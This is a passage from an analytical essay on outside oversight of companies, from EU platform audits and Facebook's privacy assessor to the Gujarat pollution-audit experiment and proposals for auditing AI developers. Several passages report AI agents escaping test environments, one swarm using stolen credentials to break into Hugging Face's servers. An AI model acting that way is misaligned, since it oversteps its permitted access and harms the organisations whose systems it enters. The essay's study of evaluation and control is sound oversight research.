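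In June 2022, after EU negotiators had agreed on the Act but before it took effect, 34 signatories adopted a longer code with 44 commitments, and each chose which to accept. The Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose, including those to elections, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Following the code became one way for companies to show they were reducing those risks.

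Twitter, now X, left the code in May 2023 under its new owner, Elon Musk. Thierry Breton, the responsible commissioner, replied that its legal obligations would remain. That September, a pilot study carried out for the code's signatories in Poland, Slovakia and Spain reported that disinformation was easier to find on X than on the other five platforms studied. The sample of three countries was small, but the study at least tried to measure what users encountered.

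The Commission endorsed the code as a formal code of conduct under the Act in February 2025, with effect from July. Signing remained voluntary, and several companies had cut back their promises beforehand. Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or to YouTube videos. The economists' models in which better monitoring discourages promises would predict such cutbacks, because signatories now had more to lose by breaking a promise. Politics may also explain them, since Meta was abandoning fact-checking in the United States at about the same time.

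EU DisinfoLab (2026), a nonprofit that studies disinformation, argued in July that the code still had no proper way to hold platforms to their commitments. If a company applies its advertising rules inconsistently or reports selectively, "there is little the Code can do". EU member states had approved guidance through the Council of Europe that recommended independent audits, sanctions and clear targets for codes like this one, but they ignored it when they negotiated the Act.

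This criticism is a little harsh about audits, because the Act's auditors have had to examine commitments under the code since it became a formal code of conduct. EU DisinfoLab's complaint about targets is stronger. Platforms count the posts they label and the accounts they close, which measures their activity. Whether stopping ten harmful incidents is an excellent or a poor result depends on whether there would otherwise have been ten or a hundred. The form Meta filed under the code in February 2026 has a space for listing the measures it has taken. A company can fill in such a list truthfully while disinformation on its platform gets worse.

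In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. The Commission found that X's blue "verified" badge misled users, that its advertising archive was inadequate and that the company obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The code also covers advertising and access for researchers, so leaving the code did not free X from similar duties. But the decision did not settle whether X was doing enough against disinformation, which the Commission had been investigating for two years.

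### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor has a right of access to the company's data and premises, and gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor recommends changes. The company then has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will make those changes or why it will not. It must publish both the audit and its response, so outsiders can compare them with the following year's.

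Companies published the first audits in late 2024. Large accounting firms carried out many of them and did not approve everything they examined. The quality of the audits is harder to judge. The Act requires "reasonable" and "effective" measures against risks but defines neither word, so auditors have relied on benchmarks that the companies supplied. An auditor can then confirm that a company meets its own idea of a reasonable measure, much as the chemical industry's certifiers could confirm that a plant had a system for setting targets.

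Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. An accounting firm has an understandable reason not to contradict a regulator during a case, but these were the obligations on which the public most needed a second opinion.

### How Facebook's assessor missed Cambridge Analytica

The FTC finalised its order against Facebook in August 2012, after accusing the company of deceiving users about their privacy. The order required Facebook to set up a comprehensive privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years for two decades. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as the assessor. The FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process, but the Daily Herald reported that the agency's own leaders recognised potential conflicts of interest in it. William Kovacic, a former commissioner, said the country had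 been trying to protect privacy "on the cheap".

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained Facebook data from the developer of a personality quiz. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, dates the collection to between 2014 and 2016. Far fewer than a million people installed the quiz, but Facebook also let apps collect information about users' friends, so the data eventually covered as many as 87 million people. PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017, which included part of this period. It found that they worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of protection, according to The Star's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018).

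PwC could reach this conclusion without anyone falsifying a document because it assessed controls that Facebook had designed, and sharing friends' data with apps was part of the design. Users could restrict the sharing, but the settings were hard to find. An assessor could still count a setting as an effective control if it worked for someone who found it. The FTC (2019) later criticized the same settings when it announced its settlement, alleging that Facebook had used deceptive disclosures and settings to undermine users' preferences and that many users did not know they needed to opt out.

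The developer also passed the data on outside Facebook's systems, where tests of Facebook's software would not have detected the transfer. Facebook learned of it from a newspaper in December 2015, midway through the period PwC was assessing. It demanded that the data be deleted but did not tell the affected users. An assessor could still have asked how Facebook handled reports of misuse and whether it checked that developers had complied.

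PwC did examine this in a later assessment and reached a different result. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that PwC found Facebook had no appropriate procedure for dealing with privacy incidents, including misuse of data by outside companies. PwC could not complete the assessment, but wrote that it would otherwise have judged the controls ineffective. Both the accounting firm and the 2012 order were unchanged. Facebook's controls may have deteriorated, but it seems more likely that PwC looked harder at this danger once it was widely known.

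The regulator also contributed to the failure. EPIC's *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order* records that the FTC did not charge Facebook with any violation of the order between 2012 and 2018, despite numerous complaints. Facebook was under a binding order backed by a government agency, but for six years it had little evidence that breaking the order would have consequences.

### What the 2019 order changed

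In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. The assessor now had to gather facts and run tests itself, and could not rely mainly on what Facebook's managers told it. The FTC could approve or remove the assessor. Facebook had to report any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users to both the assessor and the FTC within 30 days. An independent committee of Facebook's board would oversee privacy. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, would have to certify compliance every quarter and could face personal penalties for a false statement.

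The two Democrats on the five-member FTC voted against the settlement. According to techyes, one of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that Facebook could still largely decide how far to protect privacy and that the new committee had no power to take real action. Chopra was right that the order did little to restrict what data the company could collect, and even an assessor who reports more accurately on a privacy programme cannot make it strict.

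The reporting seems to have improved, because this time the regulator learned of weaknesses from the assessor. In May 2023 the FTC proposed tightening the order again, partly because the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme that the agency considered a substantial risk to the public. Meta fought the proposal in court.

### Independence, access and consequence

Members of the Oversight Board can hardly lose their seats, so they are better protected from the company they oversee than PwC or the European auditors, which can lose a client. That protection has probably helped the Board to criticise Meta openly, but it has not made Meta publish the election metrics. PwC risked losing Facebook as a client both when it cleared the company's controls and when it condemned them, so dependence alone doesn't explain why it missed the problem the first time. The standard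 it applied then was also too lenient, and nobody was pressing it to look further.

Rights of access also differ widely. The Board relies on Meta to answer its questions and admits that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". Auditors under the Digital Services Act have a legal right to data, which researchers lacked under the original disinformation code. PwC examined Facebook's controls from the inside and still reported that they were adequate. Better access would greatly help the Board, but a duty to investigate how outside developers used Facebook's data would have helped PwC far more than better access.

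The penalties are poorly matched to the platforms' promises. The Board has the most power over individual posts, where Meta has the least at stake. Platforms can leave the EU code without penalty. The law behind it allows very large fines, but regulators took more than two years to impose the first one. The FTC had the heaviest sanction but used it only after a former Cambridge Analytica employee and several journalists revealed what PwC's assessments had left out.

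## Outside overseers: who appoints them, who pays and what they may see

Before an outside overseer can check a firm, someone has to choose the overseer, pay for the work, set the standard and decide what the overseer may see. The overseer then writes a report, which the firm or a government acts on or ignores. A firm can undermine the check at any of these stages, often without asking anyone to lie.

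### How a check loses its independence

A firm that chooses its own overseer can look for a lenient one. Overseers who want more work can guess what clients prefer, so the firm doesn't have to ask for a favourable report. Outsiders have reason to be suspicious if firms change overseers after bad reports, or if no firm ever gets a bad report.

A low fee can weaken oversight even when the overseer is honest. If the fee does not cover the cost of the work, the overseer must skip some tests or lose money. A fee well below the cost of a proper inspection suggests that the overseer is not doing one.

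A firm can also get a good result by limiting what the evaluator examines. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, imagines an AI developer that hires an evaluator, agrees on a limited scope and receives a favourable report. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system even if the evaluator never looked at the main risks. The evaluator may also have helped design the controls it is judging. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may perform them. But PwC's approval of Facebook's privacy controls is a real case of a check that applied too lenient a standard. Readers can spot these problems if the report lists what the evaluator examined, which criteria it used and what it left out.

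Restricted access is harder to detect, because an overseer who sees only what the firm selects may not know what is missing. The most useful evidence is a list of requests that the firm refused. If the firm can approve the overseer's text, readers also cannot tell a mild finding from a harsh one that the firm's lawyers softened. The overseer should at least be free to disclose that the firm had the right to approve the text.

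Even an accurate report achieves little if nobody acts on it. The usual sign of inaction is that the same fault appears in successive reports.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how auditors should be chosen and paid comes from the industrial state of Gujarat in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

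The system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify any who filed false reports. An audit firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a plant that submitted no audit risked closure. But a full audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, while plants that reported a price paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), so the auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

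The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 plants, chosen at random, under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. They assigned each plant in the new system an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees covered the work and left a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

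Towards the end, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The auditors had apparently invented figures just low enough to pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limits.

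The new system cut these false reports by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors still placed 39% of their particle readings just under the limit, while the colleges found only 14% there. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, a modest fall compared with the large differences between plants. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

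How the regulator punished violations probably explains this pattern. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when a plant was less than one and a half times over, so a plant slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

The estimate for pollution is less secure than the one for false reports. It depends partly on a few plants that polluted extremely heavily under the old system, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings. They argue convincingly that those readings were genuine, because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

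Duflo and colleagues changed several things together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when they began paying auditors for accuracy, which suggests that the payments helped. Higher fees alone would probably have done little, because an auditor whom nobody checked could have kept the extra money. They tentatively put the cost at $1,300 a plant and the benefit at $7,300. Two years was too short to show whether the people doing the second measurements would eventually collude with the auditors.

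The regulator had to be willing to hear unfavourable findings about its own system. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* notes that the regulator approved the changes under study and took part in the study team.

Some of these lessons carry over to AI better than others. A second evaluator can repeat a test on the same AI model and compare the results, just as a second person can resample a chimney, but repeating the test would not show whether it measures the danger. Random assignment also requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to get to know a client.

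Dependence on clients could be worse in AI than it was in Gujarat. An audit team there could take on 15 plants, so losing one might cost it a fifteenth of its income. An evaluator that works for four AI developers might lose a quarter of its income if one of them left.

### Five designs for checking AI developers

The main proposals for AI differ in who selects the overseer and in what a developer loses if it fails.

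| Design | Who selects the overseer | Who pays | What failure costs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the developer | The developer | The developer | Reputation, unless a law adds a penalty |
| Licensed private regulator | Usually the developer, from those the government licenses | The developer | Penalties that the regulator may impose |
| Opt-in certification | The developer, if it takes part | The developer | Protection from some lawsuits |
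| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | A higher premium, or the cover it needs to operate |
| Government evaluator inside the company | The government | Taxpayers or a levy on the industry | Whatever the law allows |

The evidence from Gujarat is the obvious objection to letting developers hire their own auditors. Supporters can answer that a well-known auditor has a reputation to protect, since one scandal could cost it more than one client is worth. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better where a few large auditors dominate, and they found signs that even in Gujarat more accurate auditors could charge more. But they conclude from recent American history that even a very concentrated market does not stay reliable without a regulator watching it.

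In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that the government set the outcomes it wants instead of writing technical rules. For example, it might limit how many fraudulent transactions a bank's AI system approves. It would then license private regulators that could show they achieved those outcomes, and companies would have to buy the services of one. The private regulators would compete to invent better methods, perhaps including AI systems that constantly sample a company's transactions, and could obtain licences in several countries. When they wrote this version, Hadfield still had ties to OpenAI and Clark was by then at Anthropic.

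Independent verification organizations apply this idea to AI developers. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman propose that several licensed bodies compete to check each kind of risk, designing and running the tests themselves. Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that has written model legislation for the scheme. A 2026 Connecticut law creates a pilot with up to five such bodies, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire one.

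AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay their verifier under these schemes. Hadfield and Freedman's partial answer is that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that misled it, lost its independence or fell behind the technology. Gujarat's regulator could also strike off auditors, but they kept inventing readings because nobody repeated the measurements. The threat of losing a licence works only if the government can find out which verifiers are too lenient.

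For some harms it could count the bad outcomes, such as fraudulent payments. For rare catastrophes it would have to repeat a sample of the verifiers' tests instead. It would then need its own experts, which the scheme was supposed to make less necessary, though far fewer than if it did all the testing.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes voluntary certification for developers. Private bodies authorised by the government would check whether a developer met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits over wrongfully caused harm) when the harm came from customers misusing their models. Ball would have these bodies oversee the whole company instead of single models, because developers now update their models almost weekly. This would also cover models that a developer uses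 internally and never releases.

This bargain is weak because it gives up an existing sanction in exchange for a certificate. The more protection the certificate brings, the more a developer gains by finding an undemanding certifier, and Ball wants several certifiers to compete, though with safeguards against a race to the bottom. The protection would apply only to misuse by customers and would not cover consumer protection or civil rights claims. A developer that refused to take part would remain exposed to lawsuits.

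A smaller reward would reduce the problem. Hadfield and Freedman describe an Ohio bill under which courts would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care, but a victim could still prove otherwise. Connecticut's certificates would likewise help a company in court without fully protecting it. A California bill that offered protection from tort liability failed in 2026.

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory insurance because an insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $2 billion and estimates a 1% chance each year of having to pay the full amount. Its expected cost is $20 million a year. Requiring a safeguard that halves that chance would save the insurer an expected $10 million a year. An auditor paid by the developer has no such financial stake in judging the danger correctly.

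An essay published by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) adds that insurers can have better incentives than the people they insure. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door. Its owner has little reason to pay for that benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole street has good reason to. The essay's author works for a company that insures AI, but the argument is sound if the insurer covers a large share of the possible victims' losses. That condition is easier to meet on a street than in an AI catastrophe.

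Insurers' main difficulty is that they can't see what they are insuring. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that they don't know which models their clients run or whether the safeguards clients describe exist. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, but insurers never built a way to verify their clients' precautions, and they learned to price the risk more than to reduce it. Several large insurers, including AIG, have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer called AI too much of a "black box".

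A law could help by making developers open their systems to insurers as a condition of operating. It could also bring in more money through catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests regulators require developers to issue. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments, but would lose what they put in if a defined AI catastrophe occurred. However, investors and insurers, like the developer, would lose no more in a catastrophe than they had at stake.

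*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* collects cases in which insurance reduced harm and others in which it made clients more careless. An insurer needs someone who can judge the client's precautions. The insurer owned by America's nuclear operators relies on the industry's own inspectors for this, but AI insurers would have to set up or hire a similar inspection team.

The last design puts government evaluators inside the company, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at American reactors. A developer could neither choose these evaluators nor replace one who found a problem. But most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), and a developer could probably pay evaluators far more than the government does. Those who hope to work there later may not want to offend it. A government could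 respond with higher salaries and a waiting period before evaluators join a company they have inspected. These measures would not remove all the pressure. Staff at the Federal Aviation Administration reported strong pressure from industry even though Boeing could not dismiss them.

### What evaluators of AI models get to see

AI developers have mostly chosen their own evaluators and negotiated the terms. METR said that it tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025 in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have brought out better performance. A hurried test can reveal a dangerous capability, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

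In its report on GPT-5 that August, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information. Anthropic's 2026 terms were better in this respect because METR could publish its overall view despite the redactions.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published this advice in May 2025, when it released a later version. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but Apollo could not have stopped the release if the company had disagreed. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have also tested models before release, under voluntary agreements with developers.

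A serious incident in July 2026 led OpenAI to involve outside evaluators more closely. A swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing "employee-like access".

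If OpenAI keeps this promise, evaluators could follow a project for months and question the people working on it, which would be a large improvement on testing a nearly finished model for a short time. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may come to see its problems as the staff do, and they would still depend on the company to renew the arrangement.

### Standards for AI auditors

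The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai points out that the accord does not specify who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, publish their methods and disclose commercial relationships before they begin. Someone independent should also review their work. That review could do for AI what the second measurements did in Gujarat, but only if the reviewers repeated some of the tests. If they only read the assessors' files, they could miss invented results.

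Desai also describes a new service from AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and an organisation called AIUC. The service combines an established examination of a company's internal controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. The combination makes sense because accountants know how to examine controls and evidence, while technical evaluators know how models behave and how people attack them. Quarterly testing also suits products that change quickly. But a standard for agents that businesses buy would not necessarily cover what developers do with models before selling them, such as the test from which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

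Requiring formal qualifications could also exclude some of the most capable evaluators. An accounting firm with thousands of accredited staff may meet the requirement more easily than a small nonprofit that knows far more about frontier models. A sensible standard would test whether assessors can find known faults in a model, as well as check their certificates.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

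On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. In a statement on 9 October, quoted by ABC News, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

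Korbak gave a different account. He said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, adds that the company was still working out its internal policies during the investigation, and that Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they stood.

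The other two gave different explanations. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her this access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. The letter says she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that humans can still follow what the models do and why. He said he had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three denied leaking information to a news site about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model.

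Both sides agree that Wang opened a message she should not have seen and that Korbak and Balesni had extensive contact with outsiders. The researchers dispute that any of this broke the rules as people at OpenAI then understood them. An employer can have good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, and three people who have just lost their jobs have reason to present their conduct favourably. Without the internal policies and the investigation's findings, outsiders cannot tell who is right.

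Whoever is right, other staff may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible, because if Korbak broke a rule, they don't know which one. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or sharply narrowing outside auditors' access. They asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations.

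### Why overseers need to hear from staff

Access to documents helps an evaluator who knows which documents to ask for. Suppose a developer shows an evaluator a safety test that its model passed. An engineer may know that the model failed an earlier version of the test and that the team then made it easier. Unless someone tells the evaluator, they have little reason to ask for the earlier results.

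Laws that protect whistleblowers cover only part of what an evaluator needs. People usually blow the whistle after deciding that something is seriously wrong, and they often suffer greatly for it. An evaluator needs frank answers to ordinary questions long before then, from people who may not think anything is wrong.

AI developers have secrets worth protecting. A careless conversation could reveal how to steal a model or get around its safeguards, and a company has to be able to discipline staff who disclose such things to the wrong people. A written rule could specify which overseers staff may speak to and about what, and bind those overseers to confidentiality. It would protect employees who followed it and make it easier for the company to prove a breach. In OpenAI's case, such a rule might have prevented much of the argument between the two sides.

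Someone other than the employee's managers would also have to enforce the rule. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) suggests treating a developer's safety teams somewhat like the Federal Reserve, whose leaders the president cannot dismiss merely for making an unwelcome decision. The board would have to approve appointments to these teams, which would report directly to it. Team members would have protection from dismissal, and the teams' funding would not depend on the company's growth.

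Caputo found a gap in OpenAI's arrangements at the time. The chief executive appointed the group that reviewed safety findings, yet the board relied on that group for the information it needed to check the chief executive. The group could decide that a danger was not serious and recommend doing nothing.

Caputo designed these protections for communication inside the company, but a board could extend them to employees who work with outside evaluators. For example, it could require its safety committee's approval before the company dismisses an evaluator's main contact there. This would slow some justified dismissals, and Caputo accepts that independent safety teams would cause friction and use resources that could go elsewhere.

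A board must also be strong enough to use its powers. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but within days he was reinstated and the board was being replaced. Caputo concludes that some external regulation would be necessary even if developers adopted all of these protections.

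## AI companies' voluntary promises and whether they were kept

AI developers have made safety promises to governments as well as to the public. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, and to share what they learned with governments and one another. They promised to guard the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The companies also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated images and sound, and report publicly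 on what their models could do. The last two commitments were to research risks to society and to work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so a company whose models trailed the leaders' had promised almost nothing. In September the White House changed the threshold to cover models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. As of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law to replace them.

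### Scoring the 2023 commitments

The White House said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, but it created no way to monitor them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether the companies had kept their promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words, and looked for evidence on all 16 companies up to the end of 2024. They counted only what a company had published about itself, not leaks or news reports.

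The average score was 54%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or about 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scores, all at least 60%, went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged only a little over 50%.

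A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing anything. A company may also have good reason not to publish details of its security, since attackers could use them. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The 17% figure is better evidence that the public could not check this promise than that companies neglected it.

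The scores can also overstate how well a company kept its promises, because it could earn a point with its own documents and nobody checked whether its practice matched them. Some indicators, such as whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, are vague enough to satisfy on paper. The scores also don't show whether the White House changed any company's behaviour, because companies may already have been doing what they promised. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories could publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they did and whether they would have done it anyway.

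The study's cut-off date fell three weeks before the Biden administration left office and President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. The study therefore covers only the period when the government that had asked for the commitments was still in power. Nobody cancelled the commitments, but the study can't show how well companies kept them afterwards.

Later scorecards have tended to grade safety practices in general. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave no company better than a C+ in its December 2025 AI Safety Index. The grades reflect whether the institute thinks companies are doing enough, so a company could keep every promise it made in 2023 and still get a poor grade.

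### What happened to the safety frameworks

Companies date each version of their safety frameworks, which makes it easier to follow what became of a promise.

Many companies kept one early promise roughly on time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, reported from Paris that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had published frameworks. Google DeepMind had updated the one it first published in May 2024. xAI's was only a draft, which the company promised to revise within three months. It missed that deadline and published a finished version in August 2025.

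A deadline and attention from governments seem to have helped. But anyone can check whether a framework exists, and companies could still decide what it contained.

OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revision removed persuasion from the list of severe dangers the company tracks because OpenAI considered rules about how people use its products a better way to deal with it. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, along with the danger that a model might resist efforts to change it or shut it down. Either company may have been right about persuasion, but both could change their frameworks without anyone else's agreement.

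OpenAI's revision also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions that included announcing the change. The provision is open about competitive pressure, but under such a clause the least careful developer can give others grounds to weaken their commitments.

In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied its security standard to a model, the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The February 2026 revision dropped the pledge that would have been most burdensome to keep, which was to stop training models the company could not be sure were safe. The same revision gave outsiders more information by introducing regular risk reports, including the one that METR later examined.

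In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the pledge in early 2025 and, according to Wildeford, cited competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford says the change may have been justified, but sees a habit of making bold commitments under public scrutiny and quietly dropping them when conditions change.

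In these cases companies mostly added promises to test and report, and weakened promises that could have stopped them from building or selling something. This pattern is roughly what the economists' models predict for promises that nobody enforces, although the sample is only a handful of revisions by a few companies, and OpenAI's decision about persuasion doesn't fit the pattern neatly.

Companies weakened their promises after the Biden administration left office, which fits the idea that firms relax when the threat of regulation recedes. But competition also intensified in those years, and models approached limits that had seemed remote when companies set them. Either change could have led to the same revisions under any president.

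Wildeford points out that breaking a promise can still provoke public anger, and then government action, if people are paying attention. Courts also consider what similar companies normally do when they decide whether a company was negligent, so a developer that skips a common safety test may find it harder to defend itself. But if most developers abandon a test, a victim can no longer point to it as the industry's usual standard of care.

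### The White House accord of September 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI companies had publicly disclosed failures of their own controls. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments, as Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

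On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The six included no one from Amazon or Microsoft, although both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

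The terms fit on one page. They start from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and then call on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
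- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice.

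This design is better than the one from 2023 because it assigns people to look for failures and sends their findings to directors who do not run the company. But a board committee's independence depends on who can replace its members. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so the directors who would judge its safety work hold their seats with his consent.

The auditor's task also depends on the controls the company has built. An auditor checking whether those controls work may find that they work as designed but are much too weak. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The chemical industry's certifiers faced the same problem.

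The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and there is no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as making self-regulation Washington's formal answer to the incidents. The government took some part in making the rules by convening the companies and signing the document alongside them. But it left the companies to write the detail and apply it, so in practice the arrangement remains close to self-regulation.

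The accord adopts little of what Wang and colleagues recommended after studying the 2023 commitments. They wanted precise promises, and the accord at least specifies which bodies a company must have. They also wanted promises suited to each company's business, but the accord is aimed at developers of frontier models, and Nvidia is best known for its chips. Most importantly, they wanted promises the public could verify, but the accord provides almost no way to do so because its reports go to the company's own directors.

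### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six signatories and agreed on some. The accord named xAI, while the White House statement names SpaceX, another of Musk's companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do.

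| Date | What each company agreed to | What the announcement left open |
|---|---|---|
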